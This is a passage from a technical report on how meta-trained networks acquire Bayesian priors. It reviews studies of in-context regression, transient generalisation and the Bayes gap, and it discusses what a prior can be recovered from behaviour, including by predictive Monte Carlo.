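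A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues objected that success on a two-armed bandit after 100 million trials is little evidence of success on task distributions that nobody can solve exactly. The best decision in these bandits depends on the counts in a smooth and simple way, whereas the best move in chess or Go has no such simple relation to the position, which is why programs look ahead. The submitted abstract called this kind of meta-learning "a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, and the published one says it "might serve as" one.

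A second reviewer asked why anyone would expect the networks not to be Bayes-optimal on problems this simple, and pointed out that the evaluation used only tasks like those in training. The reviewer suggested that the extra detail in the LSTM's memory might reflect accidental patterns in the training data, and that the match could break down on new tasks. Testing this requires a problem in which the training tasks and the intended tasks call for different answers.

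### A list of regression tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) built such a problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers, networks that can use the whole history at every step and so need no running summary of it. Each task is a hidden vector v of eight numbers. An example consists of an input x, also eight numbers, and an output y = v·x plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The network receives up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output before receiving it. Doing this with fixed weights is called in-context learning.

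Before training, the researchers drew M vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one in each coordinate. Every training sequence then used one of these vectors, chosen at random, so the effective prior is uniform over the M vectors rather than the intended Gaussian.

The training loss was the squared error, which a network minimises by outputting the posterior mean. Each prior therefore defines its own ideal estimate of v. For the list of M tasks it is

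v̂ = Σ ωᵢ vᵢ, with ωᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that vector vᵢ makes on the examples so far. This is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities. For the Gaussian prior it is

v̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It is ordinary least squares with a pull toward zero, and it uses no list.

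A version with one coefficient instead of eight shows how much the two estimates can differ. Suppose the list holds only the slopes 1 and −1, and the network sees the example x = 1, y = 0.2. The list-based estimate is 0.66, because a slope of 1 fits the example better than −1. The ridge estimate is 0.2/1.25 = 0.16. After ten identical examples, the list-based estimate is 1.00 and the ridge estimate is 0.195. If the true slope is 0.2, more data makes the list-based estimator put more probability on a slope of 1, which is wrong.

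### How the network treats the list

With up to about 64 (2⁶) listed tasks, the trained transformer matched the list-based estimator. It did as well as possible on the listed tasks but poorly on new ones drawn from the Gaussian. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Its error on new tasks fell well below the list-based estimator's, while its error on the listed tasks rose above the minimum.

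Raventós and colleagues then kept each list fixed and trained the network on more sequences from it. For lists of up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the network toward the list, as one would expect. For lists of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression. The researchers place the task-diversity threshold between these two sizes. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the standard run of 128 million sequences covers each task about 3,900 times, and the network still behaves as if every sequence came with a new vector from the Gaussian.

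The paper calls this behaviour non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the distribution the network trained on. In this report's terms, the network is close to Bayes-optimal for a learned prior that differs from its effective prior. The learned prior covers every possible vector, including those never drawn in training. As a result, the network's training loss stays above the level the list-based estimator would reach.

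To test whether the network simply stores the list imprecisely, the researchers replaced each listed vector in the prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud's width to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred list. Training also doesn't always end in ridge regression. When the researchers drew the list from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the network approached the best estimator for that distribution instead.

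The number of tasks needed also grew slowly with the dimension, from roughly 2¹⁴ in eight dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, although the space of possible vectors grows exponentially. With 2²⁰ tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the list-based estimator moved further from ridge regression as the dimension rose.

This can help a designer, because a network trained on a long enough list did better on new tasks than the exact optimum of its training objective. The benefit probably does not extend to lists with the wrong proportions, because here every list was a fair sample of the intended distribution and the network only had to fill in the values between the listed ones.

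### Ridge regression first, the list later

The learned prior can also change during training while the list stays the same. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on nearly the same problem, with half the noise variance, and tracked each network's error on new tasks throughout training. For intermediate list sizes, the error first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialised in its list. This is called transient generalisation, and Panwar and others had noticed it earlier in the same kind of problem.

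| Tasks on the list | Course of training | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Heads straight for the list-based estimator | List-based |
| 6 to 8 | Turns partly toward ridge regression on the way | List-based |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then leaves it | List-based |
| 182 to 256 | Approaches ridge regression, then partly leaves it | In between |
| 362 or more | Goes to ridge regression and stays there | Ridge regression |

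A network trained on 64 tasks can therefore have two quite different learned priors depending on when training stops, although its tasks are sampled from the same distribution at every step.

Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern with a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose one applies Bayes' rule to the network's weights, given n training samples. The posterior then favours the solution with the lowest value of

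n × loss + λ × ln n,

up to smaller terms, where λ measures the solution's complexity as an effective number of parameters. When n is small, complexity counts for more, and a simple solution with a slightly higher loss wins. When n is large, the more accurate solution wins. The switch comes when n / ln n exceeds the difference in complexity divided by the difference in loss. If the complexities differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the switch comes at about n = 9,100. If the losses differ by only 0.001, it comes at about n = 117,000.

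The list-based estimator is more accurate than ridge regression here, but also more complex. As the list gets longer, its complexity grows and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the switch comes later. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimated λ of their trained networks rose with the length of the list, passing the value for ridge regression at about the list sizes where transient generalisation begins. Above 32 tasks the estimate stopped rising, which the theory did not predict. They suggest that the networks may only partly approximate the list-based estimator.

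The argument applies Bayes' rule to the choice among solutions during training, which is separate from inference about tasks within an episode. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference over weights, and the paper claims only that the two are qualitatively similar.

### Trading fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into a formula that gives numerical predictions. They studied regression, classification, and a problem in which balls are drawn with replacement from one of M urns and the network predicts the type of the next ball. For each, they defined a memorising predictor, whose prior is the list, and a generalising predictor, whose prior is the distribution the list came from. For the urns, the generalising predictor adds one to the count of each type and divides by the new total. With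 two types, this is the (k+1)/(n+2) rule from the coin example.

After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorising predictor is

c × N^(1−a) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^b − K_gen^b).

Here ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. K_mem and K_gen measure the complexity of the two predictors, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the trained networks. Nobody can compute the complexity exactly, so the researchers compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the smallest file size as an estimate. The memorising predictor includes the whole list, so its file grows with M. Early in training N is small, so the second term dominates and the formula favours the generalising predictor, but later the first term can overtake it.

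The model's forecast at each step is the average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by these odds. When the three numbers were fitted to part of the data from 11 training runs, the model closely reproduced the transformers' outputs, including at combinations of M and N not used for fitting. The mean R² was 0.97 in regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. These figures cover only sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues leave new tasks, where the two priors differ most, for later work.

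Setting the log odds to zero gives the training time at which the memorising predictor takes over:

N* = [ln 2 × (K_mem^b − K_gen^b) / (c × ΔL)]^(1/(1−a)).

If a were one half, halving ΔL would quadruple this time even if complexity stayed the same. The formula predicts that the time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and this held in the urn experiments. If the two predictors give nearly the same output on training tasks, the time can be longer than any practical training run.

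### Networks between two priors

Such a weighted average raises a problem for the idea of a learned prior, because its weight stays fixed throughout an episode. Suppose the list holds two coins, with chances of heads of 0.2 and 0.8, and the weight is one half. After a thousand heads in a row, the memorising predictor gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the generalising predictor gives nearly 1, so the average is 0.9. It will stay there however many more heads follow. A Bayesian who put half of the prior on the two listed coins and half on all possible biases would shift almost all the weight to the second half, because the heads are much more likely under it, and the forecast would approach 1.

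The averaged predictor isn't exactly Bayes-optimal for any prior over coins. Under any such prior, heads-heads-tails and heads-tails-heads have the same probability, because only the counts matter. The averaged predictor gives them probabilities of 0.08169 and 0.08167, a difference far too small to matter in practice.

The problem arises only near the crossover. For most list sizes and training times, one of the two predictors has nearly all the weight, and the network has that predictor's prior. Near the crossover, if Wurgaft and colleagues' model is right, one can say how far the network is from each ideal predictor but not what prior it has learned.

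### The Bayes gap

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use a measure of this distance that exists whether or not the network has a prior. Fix a history and a new input. Let q be the network's prediction, and let μ and s² be the posterior mean and variance of the true value. The expected squared error is then (q − μ)² + s². Averaging over histories gives

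total error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average of (q − μ)², and more or better training can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains about the task, and only more examples within the episode can reduce it. These two terms are the squared-error counterparts of the divergence and entropy in the earlier split of log loss.

In the example with slopes 1 and −1, after the single observation x = 1, y = 0.2, the posterior mean at x = 1 is 0.66 and the posterior variance is 0.56. A network that predicts 0.16, the ridge estimate, has a Bayes gap of 0.25 at that history. If the tasks came from the Gaussian, the same network would have no gap, so the gap depends on which distribution one treats as true. Above the task-diversity threshold, the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained have a positive gap for the list of training tasks, which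 is their excess training loss, and a very small gap for the Gaussian.

The split itself needs few assumptions: squared error, bounded target functions, and independent noise with mean zero. Wakayama and Suzuki also prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap, which needs many more. The network must be a simplified transformer that gives equal attention to every example, so that the order of the examples cannot matter. Training must find the exact minimum of the loss on its data. The inputs must be bounded, and the ideal prediction must change smoothly when an example changes. Each of the N training sequences has its own freshly drawn target function and contains p examples. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is then

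m^(−2r/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where m is the number of features the network computes from each example, r is between 0 and 1 and measures the smoothness, and d is the number of inputs plus one. More features reduce the first term and increase the second. With eight inputs and r = 1, the best choice of m makes the sum of the first two terms shrink like (pN)^(−2/11), so halving it takes about 45 times as much data. This is an upper limit, and a real network can do better.

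In an experiment with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks, the Bayes gap generally fell as either N or p grew. A formula combining N and p fit the measured gaps with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.03 for N alone and 0.02 for p alone. Wakayama and Suzuki treat this as support for the general form of the bound but do not claim that its exponents are tight.

Their title seems to contradict the "non-Bayesian" in Raventós and colleagues' title because the two papers study different kinds of training. When every sequence brings a new function, more sequences also mean more tasks, and the network approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor for the distribution the tasks are drawn from. Raventós and colleagues repeat a fixed list of tasks, so a longer run adds sequences but no new tasks, and the bound does not cover that case.

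### Short, ambiguous histories

Measuring the divergence from the ideal forecast at each position shows where in an episode the network goes wrong, which the total Bayes gap does not. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) did this in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*. They trained transformers of four sizes on 200-symbol sequences generated by about 12,000 hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a symbol from each. The hidden Markov models were all built from shared parts, and the researchers could compute the exact Bayesian forecast.

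The networks matched the ideal forecast at the start, did noticeably worse after a few symbols, and then improved steadily as the task became clear from the sequence. Larger networks had smaller errors, but networks of every size showed the early rise in error. Giving short sequences more weight in training did not significantly help.

A wrong prior could produce errors in this region, since that is where the prior matters most. Matching the first forecast only shows that the average over tasks is right, and many priors share the same average. Gagnon and colleagues offer another explanation, that a short history is compatible with many tasks and a network that spends the same amount of computation on every symbol cannot average over all of them accurately. To test this, they built a predictor that samples several candidate tasks and averages the resulting forecasts. It came closer to the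 ideal than small networks did on their own, and more samples helped, but it did worse than the largest network on its own.

If they are right, these errors come from limited computation, and the network may have learned the correct prior without being able to use it fully. Such a network can look as if it had a different prior, like the policy that could not remember its first pull.

### Size, weight decay and training time

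Task frequencies alone therefore do not determine the learned prior, and several experiments changed the other factors. Raventós and colleagues varied weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training. Raising it over three orders of magnitude steadily lowered the task-diversity threshold, so networks switched to the Gaussian prior with fewer training tasks. They also performed worse overall.

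Network size has the opposite effect, at least up to a point. The standard transformer, with eight layers and 128 numbers per position, had a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. A transformer with half as many layers and half the width had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². With 2¹³ tasks on the list, more training therefore moves the larger network toward the list and the smaller one toward the Gaussian. Widening or deepening the small network raised its threshold, but widening the standard one made no difference. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorise more, which their formula represents as a lower penalty for complexity.

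The effect of training time is clear for short lists and disputed for long ones. Carroll and colleagues' theory implies that networks should always end up using the list-based estimator, yet their networks stayed with ridge regression on lists of 362 tasks or more. They leave open whether limited capacity, too little training or a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference explains this. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks four times longer, for two million steps, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree, because their networks in the urn problem kept drifting slowly toward memorising even on long lists. The two results come from different problems, and neither can show what would happen with unlimited training.

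The optimiser matters because it determines which of the available solutions training reaches. Raventós and colleagues compared pairs of networks by mixing their weights in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. When they mixed a network trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks with one trained on unlimited tasks, the loss rose steeply between the two. Networks trained on larger finite sets of tasks showed no barrier, which suggests that gradient descent had reached the same region of weights as it does with unlimited tasks, although solutions with a lower training loss exist elsewhere.

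In Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also made networks follow the predicted path from generalising to memorising more closely. In the longest runs the effect faded, and the networks approached memorisation more slowly than the formula predicted.

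## How much of the prior can behaviour reveal in principle?

The regression and urn experiments compared each network with predictors whose priors the researchers had chosen. Someone who receives a trained system without its training records can infer its prior only from its behaviour. Even if the system is exactly Bayes-optimal and can be run any number of times, an observer may be unable to recover the prior. How much of it they can recover depends on how long the episodes last and on whether the system predicts or acts.

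### Predictors with no time limit

A predictor's forecasts determine the probability it gives to every sequence. For example, the probability it gives to heads-heads-tails is its first forecast of heads, times its forecast of heads after one head, times its forecast of tails after two heads. The predictor is exchangeable if the probability of each sequence depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, not their order. An ideal coin predictor is exchangeable because a coin's bias stays the same from toss to toss.

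De Finetti's theorem gives the converse for sequences that can continue forever. If a coin predictor is exchangeable at every length, there is exactly one prior over coins for which its forecasts are ideal. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) reviews the general version, which also covers sequences of numbers, and explains where the prior comes from. If the predictor generates sequences by sampling each toss from its own forecast, the share of heads in each sequence settles at some value, and the distribution of these values across sequences is the prior.

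The prior is easy to recover from forecasts alone when they follow the rule (k+1)/(n+2), the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses. Under this rule, every number of heads from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n+1). As n grows, the distribution of the share of heads therefore approaches a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is the prior behind the rule.

The theorem does not imply that anyone drew coins from this prior. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown. An agent who considers the order of the draws uninformative will forecast as if somebody had picked the composition at random, although nobody did. Likewise, for a trained network, the theorem gives the learned prior, not the effective one.

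Some predictors have no prior of this kind. Fortini and Petrone state two conditions that together are equivalent to exchangeability. For coin tosses, the forecast must depend only on the counts so far, and after every history the predictor must assign heads-tails and tails-heads the same probability for the next two tosses. The fixed-weight average of a memorising and a generalising predictor meets the first condition but narrowly fails the second.

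A similar theorem, by Diaconis and Freedman, covers sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. If the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other symbol, and every symbol keeps recurring forever, the theorem guarantees a prior over tables of transition probabilities. The long-run transition frequencies reveal this prior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses the theorem to study transformers trained on such sequences.

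### Forecasts over a fixed horizon

Meta-training uses episodes of some finite length T. The probability of a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses is the average of p^k (1−p)^(n−k) over the prior. Multiplying this out leaves only powers of p up to p^n, so the forecasts for T tosses depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^T, which are the first T moments of the prior. The forecasts also determine each of these moments, since the probability of m heads in a row is the average of p^m. Behaviour over T tosses therefore gives no information about the prior beyond its first T moments.

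Consider three ways of supplying coins:

- Every coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, with equal odds.
- The bias follows a Beta(0.889, 0.889) distribution, which covers every value between 0 and 1 and is slightly denser near the ends than the uniform distribution.
- 64% of the coins are fair, 18% are two-headed and 18% are two-tailed.

In all three, p averages 0.5, p² averages 0.34 and p³ averages 0.26. The table gives the ideal probability of heads on the next toss.

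| History | Bias 0.2 or 0.8 | Beta(0.889, 0.889) | Fair, two-headed or two-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One head | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Two heads | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| Three heads | 0.791 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| Ten heads | 0.800 | 0.925 | 0.998 |

The two distributions give the same forecasts for the first three tosses after every history, so a network trained on three-toss episodes has the same optimum whichever distribution supplied its coins. An observer can run the network for a fourth toss, but the loss never scored that forecast, so it reflects only how the network happens to generalise. Behaviour within the three-toss horizon is compatible with the system assigning either 0 or 18% probability to a two-headed coin.

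At a fixed horizon, more than one Bayesian predictor can be optimal for the prediction objective. With three-toss episodes, the ideal predictors for all three priors reach the lowest possible loss. *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post on this question, reports that only the predictor with the correct model of the data is optimal, which is too strong in this case.

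Outside knowledge can settle what behaviour leaves undetermined. If the observer knows that there are only G kinds of coin, the unknowns are G biases and G − 1 frequencies, or 2G − 1 numbers. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) points out that N tosses per coin provide only N statistics for estimating them, so N must be at least 2G − 1, and credits Teicher with showing in 1961 that this is also enough. Two kinds of coin give three unknowns, so three tosses identify them and two do not. With three tosses, an observer who knew that there were only two kinds could rule out the other priors in the table and recover the biases 0.2 and 0.8.

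Longer episodes also help. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives a method for recovering the distribution of biases from t tosses per coin, to within an earth mover's distance of order 1/t. This distance is the smallest average shift in the biases that turns one distribution into the other. It is about 0.26 between the first and third priors in the table. Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20-toss episodes, which fix 20 moments and so leave much less room for disagreement, though still some.

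### One forecast and indistinguishable tasks

A forecast at a single history reveals less about the prior than the full set of forecasts does. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression task that has two unknown coefficients. They compare a Gaussian prior for the coefficients with a "spike-and-slab" prior, which mixes a sharp peak at zero with a broad spread. After the single example x = (1, 1), y = 1, both posteriors have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so both predict an average output of 0 for the input (1, −1). The full predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior, but a network that outputs only an average gives the same answer in both cases. Squared-error comparisons like those of Raventós and colleagues would therefore not separate the two priors at this history, although they might at others.

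If tasks θ₁ and θ₂ give every history the same probability, whatever the agent does, then at any horizon its behaviour depends only on their combined prior probability. At a history h, the two tasks' contribution to the sum over tasks is [P(θ₁) + P(θ₂)] P(h | θ₁), multiplied by a forecast or value that is the same for both. For example, if two builders worked from identical plans, the robot chef's behaviour could not show how many of its training kitchens each had built.

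### Choices and regions of priors

Many priors can share the same best action, so an actor's behaviour may not identify its prior. In the problem with the safe arm and the risky arm, an observer who sees a policy try the risky arm and leave after a failure learns that w, the share of good tasks, lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Watching more episodes does not narrow this range.

Changing the payments can narrow the range. Suppose the safe arm pays s, between 0.2 and 0.8, and the policy learns s at the start of the episode. By the same calculation as before, trying the risky arm is worthwhile when w exceeds 2(s − 0.2)/(2 − s), and staying with it after a failure is worthwhile when w exceeds 4(s − 0.2)/(3s).

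| Safe payment | Safe arm twice | Risky arm, then leave after a failure | Risky arm twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | w below 0.25 | w from 0.25 to 0.667 | w above 0.667 |
| 0.5 | w below 0.4 | w from 0.4 to 0.8 | w above 0.8 |
| 0.6 | w below 0.571 | w from 0.571 to 0.889 | w above 0.889 |

At all three payments, a policy trained at w = 0.6 tries the risky arm and leaves after a failure, so w must lie between 0.571 and 0.667. If the policy still tries the risky arm when the safe arm pays 0.61 but chooses the safe arm when it pays 0.62, w must lie between 0.590 and 0.609. With payments spaced closely enough, the observer can determine w to any precision.

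This works only if training included episodes with these payments. A policy trained only with s = 0.5 has no experience with s = 0.61, so its response there need not be optimal for any w. The payment must also be independent of the task. If good tasks tended to come with high safe payments, the payment itself would be evidence about the task, each payment would have its own w, and combining the intervals would give a wrong answer. If training uses only the three payments in the table and w is 0.6, an observer can determine only that w lies between 0.571 and 0.667.

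Invented histories have the same weakness. An observer could feed a policy that always plays safe a history in which the risky arm gave a reward, then try to infer the policy's prior on the bad task from what it does next. But if that history had probability zero by the end of training, the training objective does not constrain the response.

Choices with some randomness can reveal more than strictly optimal ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the Boltzmann-rational policy among its models of behaviour. This policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how sharply the policy favours better actions. On a final pull with s = 0.5 and no earlier evidence, its log odds of choosing the risky arm are β(0.6w − 0.3). If β is 10 and the policy picks the risky arm 73% of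 the time, w is about 0.67. An observer who wrongly assumed that β was 20 would get 0.58, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed model of the noise.

Finding a prior that fits a policy's behaviour is also weak evidence that the system holds a belief, because under certain conditions, such as a finite set of tasks, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well on every task and better on some.

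### Probability and the scale of rewards

All these intervals for w assume that the observer knows how much a reward counts in each task, which cannot be inferred from choices alone. We can multiply all the rewards in task θ by a positive factor c(θ), divide P(θ) by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The product of probability and reward then changes by the same constant factor in every task, so every policy keeps its rank. For example, the policy that is optimal at w = 0.6 is also optimal at w = 1/7 if rewards in the good task count nine times as much.

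Evidence within the episode does not help, because the likelihood P(h | θ) multiplies the product for each task in the same way under both descriptions. Varying the safe payment does not help either, because the factor applies to both arms' rewards in the good task. The interval from 0.590 to 0.609 therefore holds only for an observer who assumes that rewards count equally in both tasks. This is the identity for loss weights applied in reverse. An observer who sees only the behaviour cannot separate the product into a prior and a reward scale.

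Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane analysed in 1990. Suppose a dollar is worth 100 yen if state A occurs and 150 yen if state B occurs, and an agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar in A and a dollar in B. An observer who assumes that a dollar is equally valuable in both states infers that A has a probability of 1/2. But the agent is then also indifferent between 100 yen in A and 150 yen in B, so an observer who assumes that a yen is equally valuable in both states infers a probability of 3/5 from the same choices.

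*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) states the general problem. If an agent maximises expected utility and gives every state a positive probability μ(s), then any other belief μ̃ that is positive everywhere fits the same preferences once the utility in each state is multiplied by μ(s)/μ̃(s). Even a complete record of the agent's preferences therefore cannot distinguish the two beliefs. Savage's method of deriving probabilities from choices gets a unique answer by assuming that a prize has the same value in every state, an assumption that choices cannot confirm.

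One limit to this freedom is that rescaling never changes the support of the prior, because no finite factor turns a probability of zero into a positive one. We can sometimes tell from choices whether a task has any weight at all, even when we cannot tell how much.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has the same problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats a data source as a function from rewards to observations, so even unlimited data cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same observations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites an extreme case from Ng and Russell (2000), in which a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy because it makes every action optimal. If we assume that the policy gives every optimal action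 a positive probability, a reward of zero everywhere no longer fits a policy that never pulls the risky arm.

If both the prior and the reward are unknown, some combination of the two can explain almost any behaviour. *Revealed Information* (2024), an economic study of what choices imply about a decision maker's information, calls the question trivial in this form, because one can always pick a prior and a utility function that make the decision maker indifferent among all the actions they take. The paper instead fixes the utility function, finds every prior that fits the choices, and then repeats this for other utility functions.

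Under stronger assumptions, choices can reveal both the utilities and the prior. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) analyses a model of people who weigh the cost of paying attention before they choose. When observable factors shift the value of the options, people's choices can identify their utilities and, once those are known, their prior, even if it is mistaken. These results depend on the model of choice, which a neural network may not satisfy.

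Priors are easier to infer from the behaviour of trained policies than from that of people, because a policy's rewards are in its training code. A designer who has kept the code and the loss weights can fix the scale of rewards and ask which priors fit the behaviour. Someone who has only the finished policy has to assume a scale, and the prior they infer will depend on it.

### Policies that do not adapt

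A prior does not show in behaviour when the best policy ignores the evidence. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied when this happens in a two-armed bandit. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other has a mean reward μ, drawn for each episode from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Each pull of this arm gives μ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_l. An episode lasts T pulls, which they call the agent's lifetime.

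They assume that the agent pulls the uncertain arm n times, estimates μ by combining the prior with the payments it received, and then stays with whichever arm looks better. The expected total is

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ̂ is the estimate after n pulls. The first term is the average cost of exploring, and the second is what the agent gains afterward from having found a good arm. Calculating the best n for many values of σ_p and σ_l gives two regions with a sharp edge between them. In one, the agent explores and learns. In the other, the best n is zero and the agent always takes the arm that pays 0.

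Not exploring can be optimal even when learning would be easy. If there is no noise, a single pull reveals μ. With σ_p = 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in 2.3% of episodes, and an agent that switched to it only in those episodes would gain about 0.0042 per pull, averaged over all episodes. The pull that reveals μ lowers reward by 1 on average, so exploring is worthwhile only if the episode lasts at least 237 pulls. When episodes last 100 pulls, the best policy never explores for any σ_p below about 0.58, so it is the same whether the uncertain arm is better in 4% of episodes or in none.

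Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks with the RL² method across a grid of values for σ_p and σ_l. To measure exploration, they tested the networks on bandits where μ was always −1, so that every pull of the uncertain arm counted as exploration. As the theory predicted, the networks fell into two regions, and longer lifetimes moved the boundary in favour of learning. Networks from the non-learning region chose the arm that pays 0 even in episodes where the uncertain arm was better.

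The lifetime had a similar effect in a grid world with three rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of eleven places farther away. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. Agents trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained with still longer lifetimes searched for the largest. The behaviour of the short-lifetime agents therefore contains no information about how often training put the largest reward in each of its eleven places. These agents still did not explore when tested over longer lifetimes, and their return per step fell as the test lifetime moved further from the training lifetime.

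Near the edge of the learning region, it is hard to tell from behaviour even which side of the edge the training tasks came from. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on one setting just inside the region, varying only their random starting weights. Some explored to varying degrees, and others never pulled the uncertain arm. Exploring and not exploring earn almost the same return in that setting, and training can produce either. An observer who assumed that a non-exploring network was Bayes-optimal would wrongly conclude that its training tasks came from outside the learning region.

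## Which methods recover the prior from a trained system?

Researchers can recover a prior within these limits in several ways. Most of these methods apply to predictors, whose forecasts are already probabilities, and very little work exists on policies that act.

### Comparison with reference predictors

The most common method, used by Raventós and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues, is to compute the ideal forecasts under several candidate priors and pick the prior whose forecasts are closest to the network's. The candidates must be simple enough to compute with, and the method always picks one of them, even if the network learned a prior that is not among them.

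It can also go wrong because different posteriors can produce the same forecast, as the Gaussian and spike-and-slab priors did in the regression example. Comparing full forecasts instead of averages helps little when each observation is one of a few symbols because, as Aswadi and colleagues point out, the forecast then depends only on the mean of the posterior. Suppose one prior puts nearly all coins close to fair, as a Beta(50, 50) distribution does, and another makes half the coins two-headed and half two-tailed. Both forecast heads with probability 1/2 before the first toss. After one head, the first forecast is 0.505 and the second is 1. An observer can tell the two priors apart only by following how the forecasts change as the sequence gets longer.

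### Predictive Monte Carlo

Predictive Monte Carlo does this with sequences that the network generates itself. Fortini and Petrone introduced it in statistics in 2020, and Aswadi and colleagues believe they are the first to apply it to transformers trained on many tasks. For a coin predictor it works as follows:

1. Start the network with an empty prompt.
2. Sample a toss from its forecast, add the toss to the history, sample the next one, and continue for N steps. This is one rollout.
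3. Estimate the task from the finished sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads.
4. Repeat R times. The R estimates are an approximate sample from the learned prior.

If each rollout starts from observed tosses instead of an empty prompt, the estimates are a sample from the posterior after those tosses. The method needs R × N forecasts but no candidate priors and no access to the network's internals.

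Aswadi and colleagues first tested this method on a small transformer trained on sequences of 511 coin tosses, with every bias equally likely. They ran 1,000 rollouts of 450 tosses each. From an empty prompt, the shares of heads were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like the training prior. They then gave the network 32 tosses with five heads, for which the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The shares of heads in these rollouts closely matched that posterior. These results indicate that the network learned the training prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

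A rollout of finite length blurs the result slightly. The share of heads in 450 tosses has a standard deviation of up to 0.024 around the coin's bias, so a prior containing only fair coins would appear as a narrow hump. The training horizon matters more. All the rollouts here were shorter than the training sequences, but a network trained on three-toss episodes would limit usable rollouts to three tosses. The three priors that share their first three moments would then all give zero, one, two and three heads with probabilities of 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26, so the method could not tell them apart.

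In the main experiments, Aswadi and colleagues trained networks on three families of tasks. For each family, they used lists of M tasks from a broad distribution, for many values of M.

| Family | Hidden task | Estimate from each rollout | Generated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns with 12 types of ball | 12 proportions | Share of each type | 255 from an empty prompt |
| Linear regression | 8 coefficients | Ordinary least squares | 56 pairs of input and output |
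| Markov chains with 10 states | Table of transition probabilities | Smoothed counts of transitions | 400 |

The regression transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained output only an average for each input, so one can't sample realistic noisy outputs from them. Aswadi and colleagues instead trained networks that assign a probability to each of 256 ranges of output. In each rollout step, they drew the input themselves and sampled the output from the network.

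The method recovered the training prior in every family when the task list was short (M = 8 for urns and regression, M = 4 for Markov chains). The posterior after a prompt from a listed task also matched the one computed from the list. The match was looser for Markov chains, where a network of about 100,000 parameters has to track a task with 90 free numbers, while the urn network, of about the same size, tracks only 11.

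The task-diversity threshold and transient generalisation also appeared in the recovered posteriors. As the list length M grew, the recovered posteriors moved away from the posterior based on the list and toward the one based on the broad distribution. The recovered priors were less informative at large M, because a long random list looks much like the distribution it came from.

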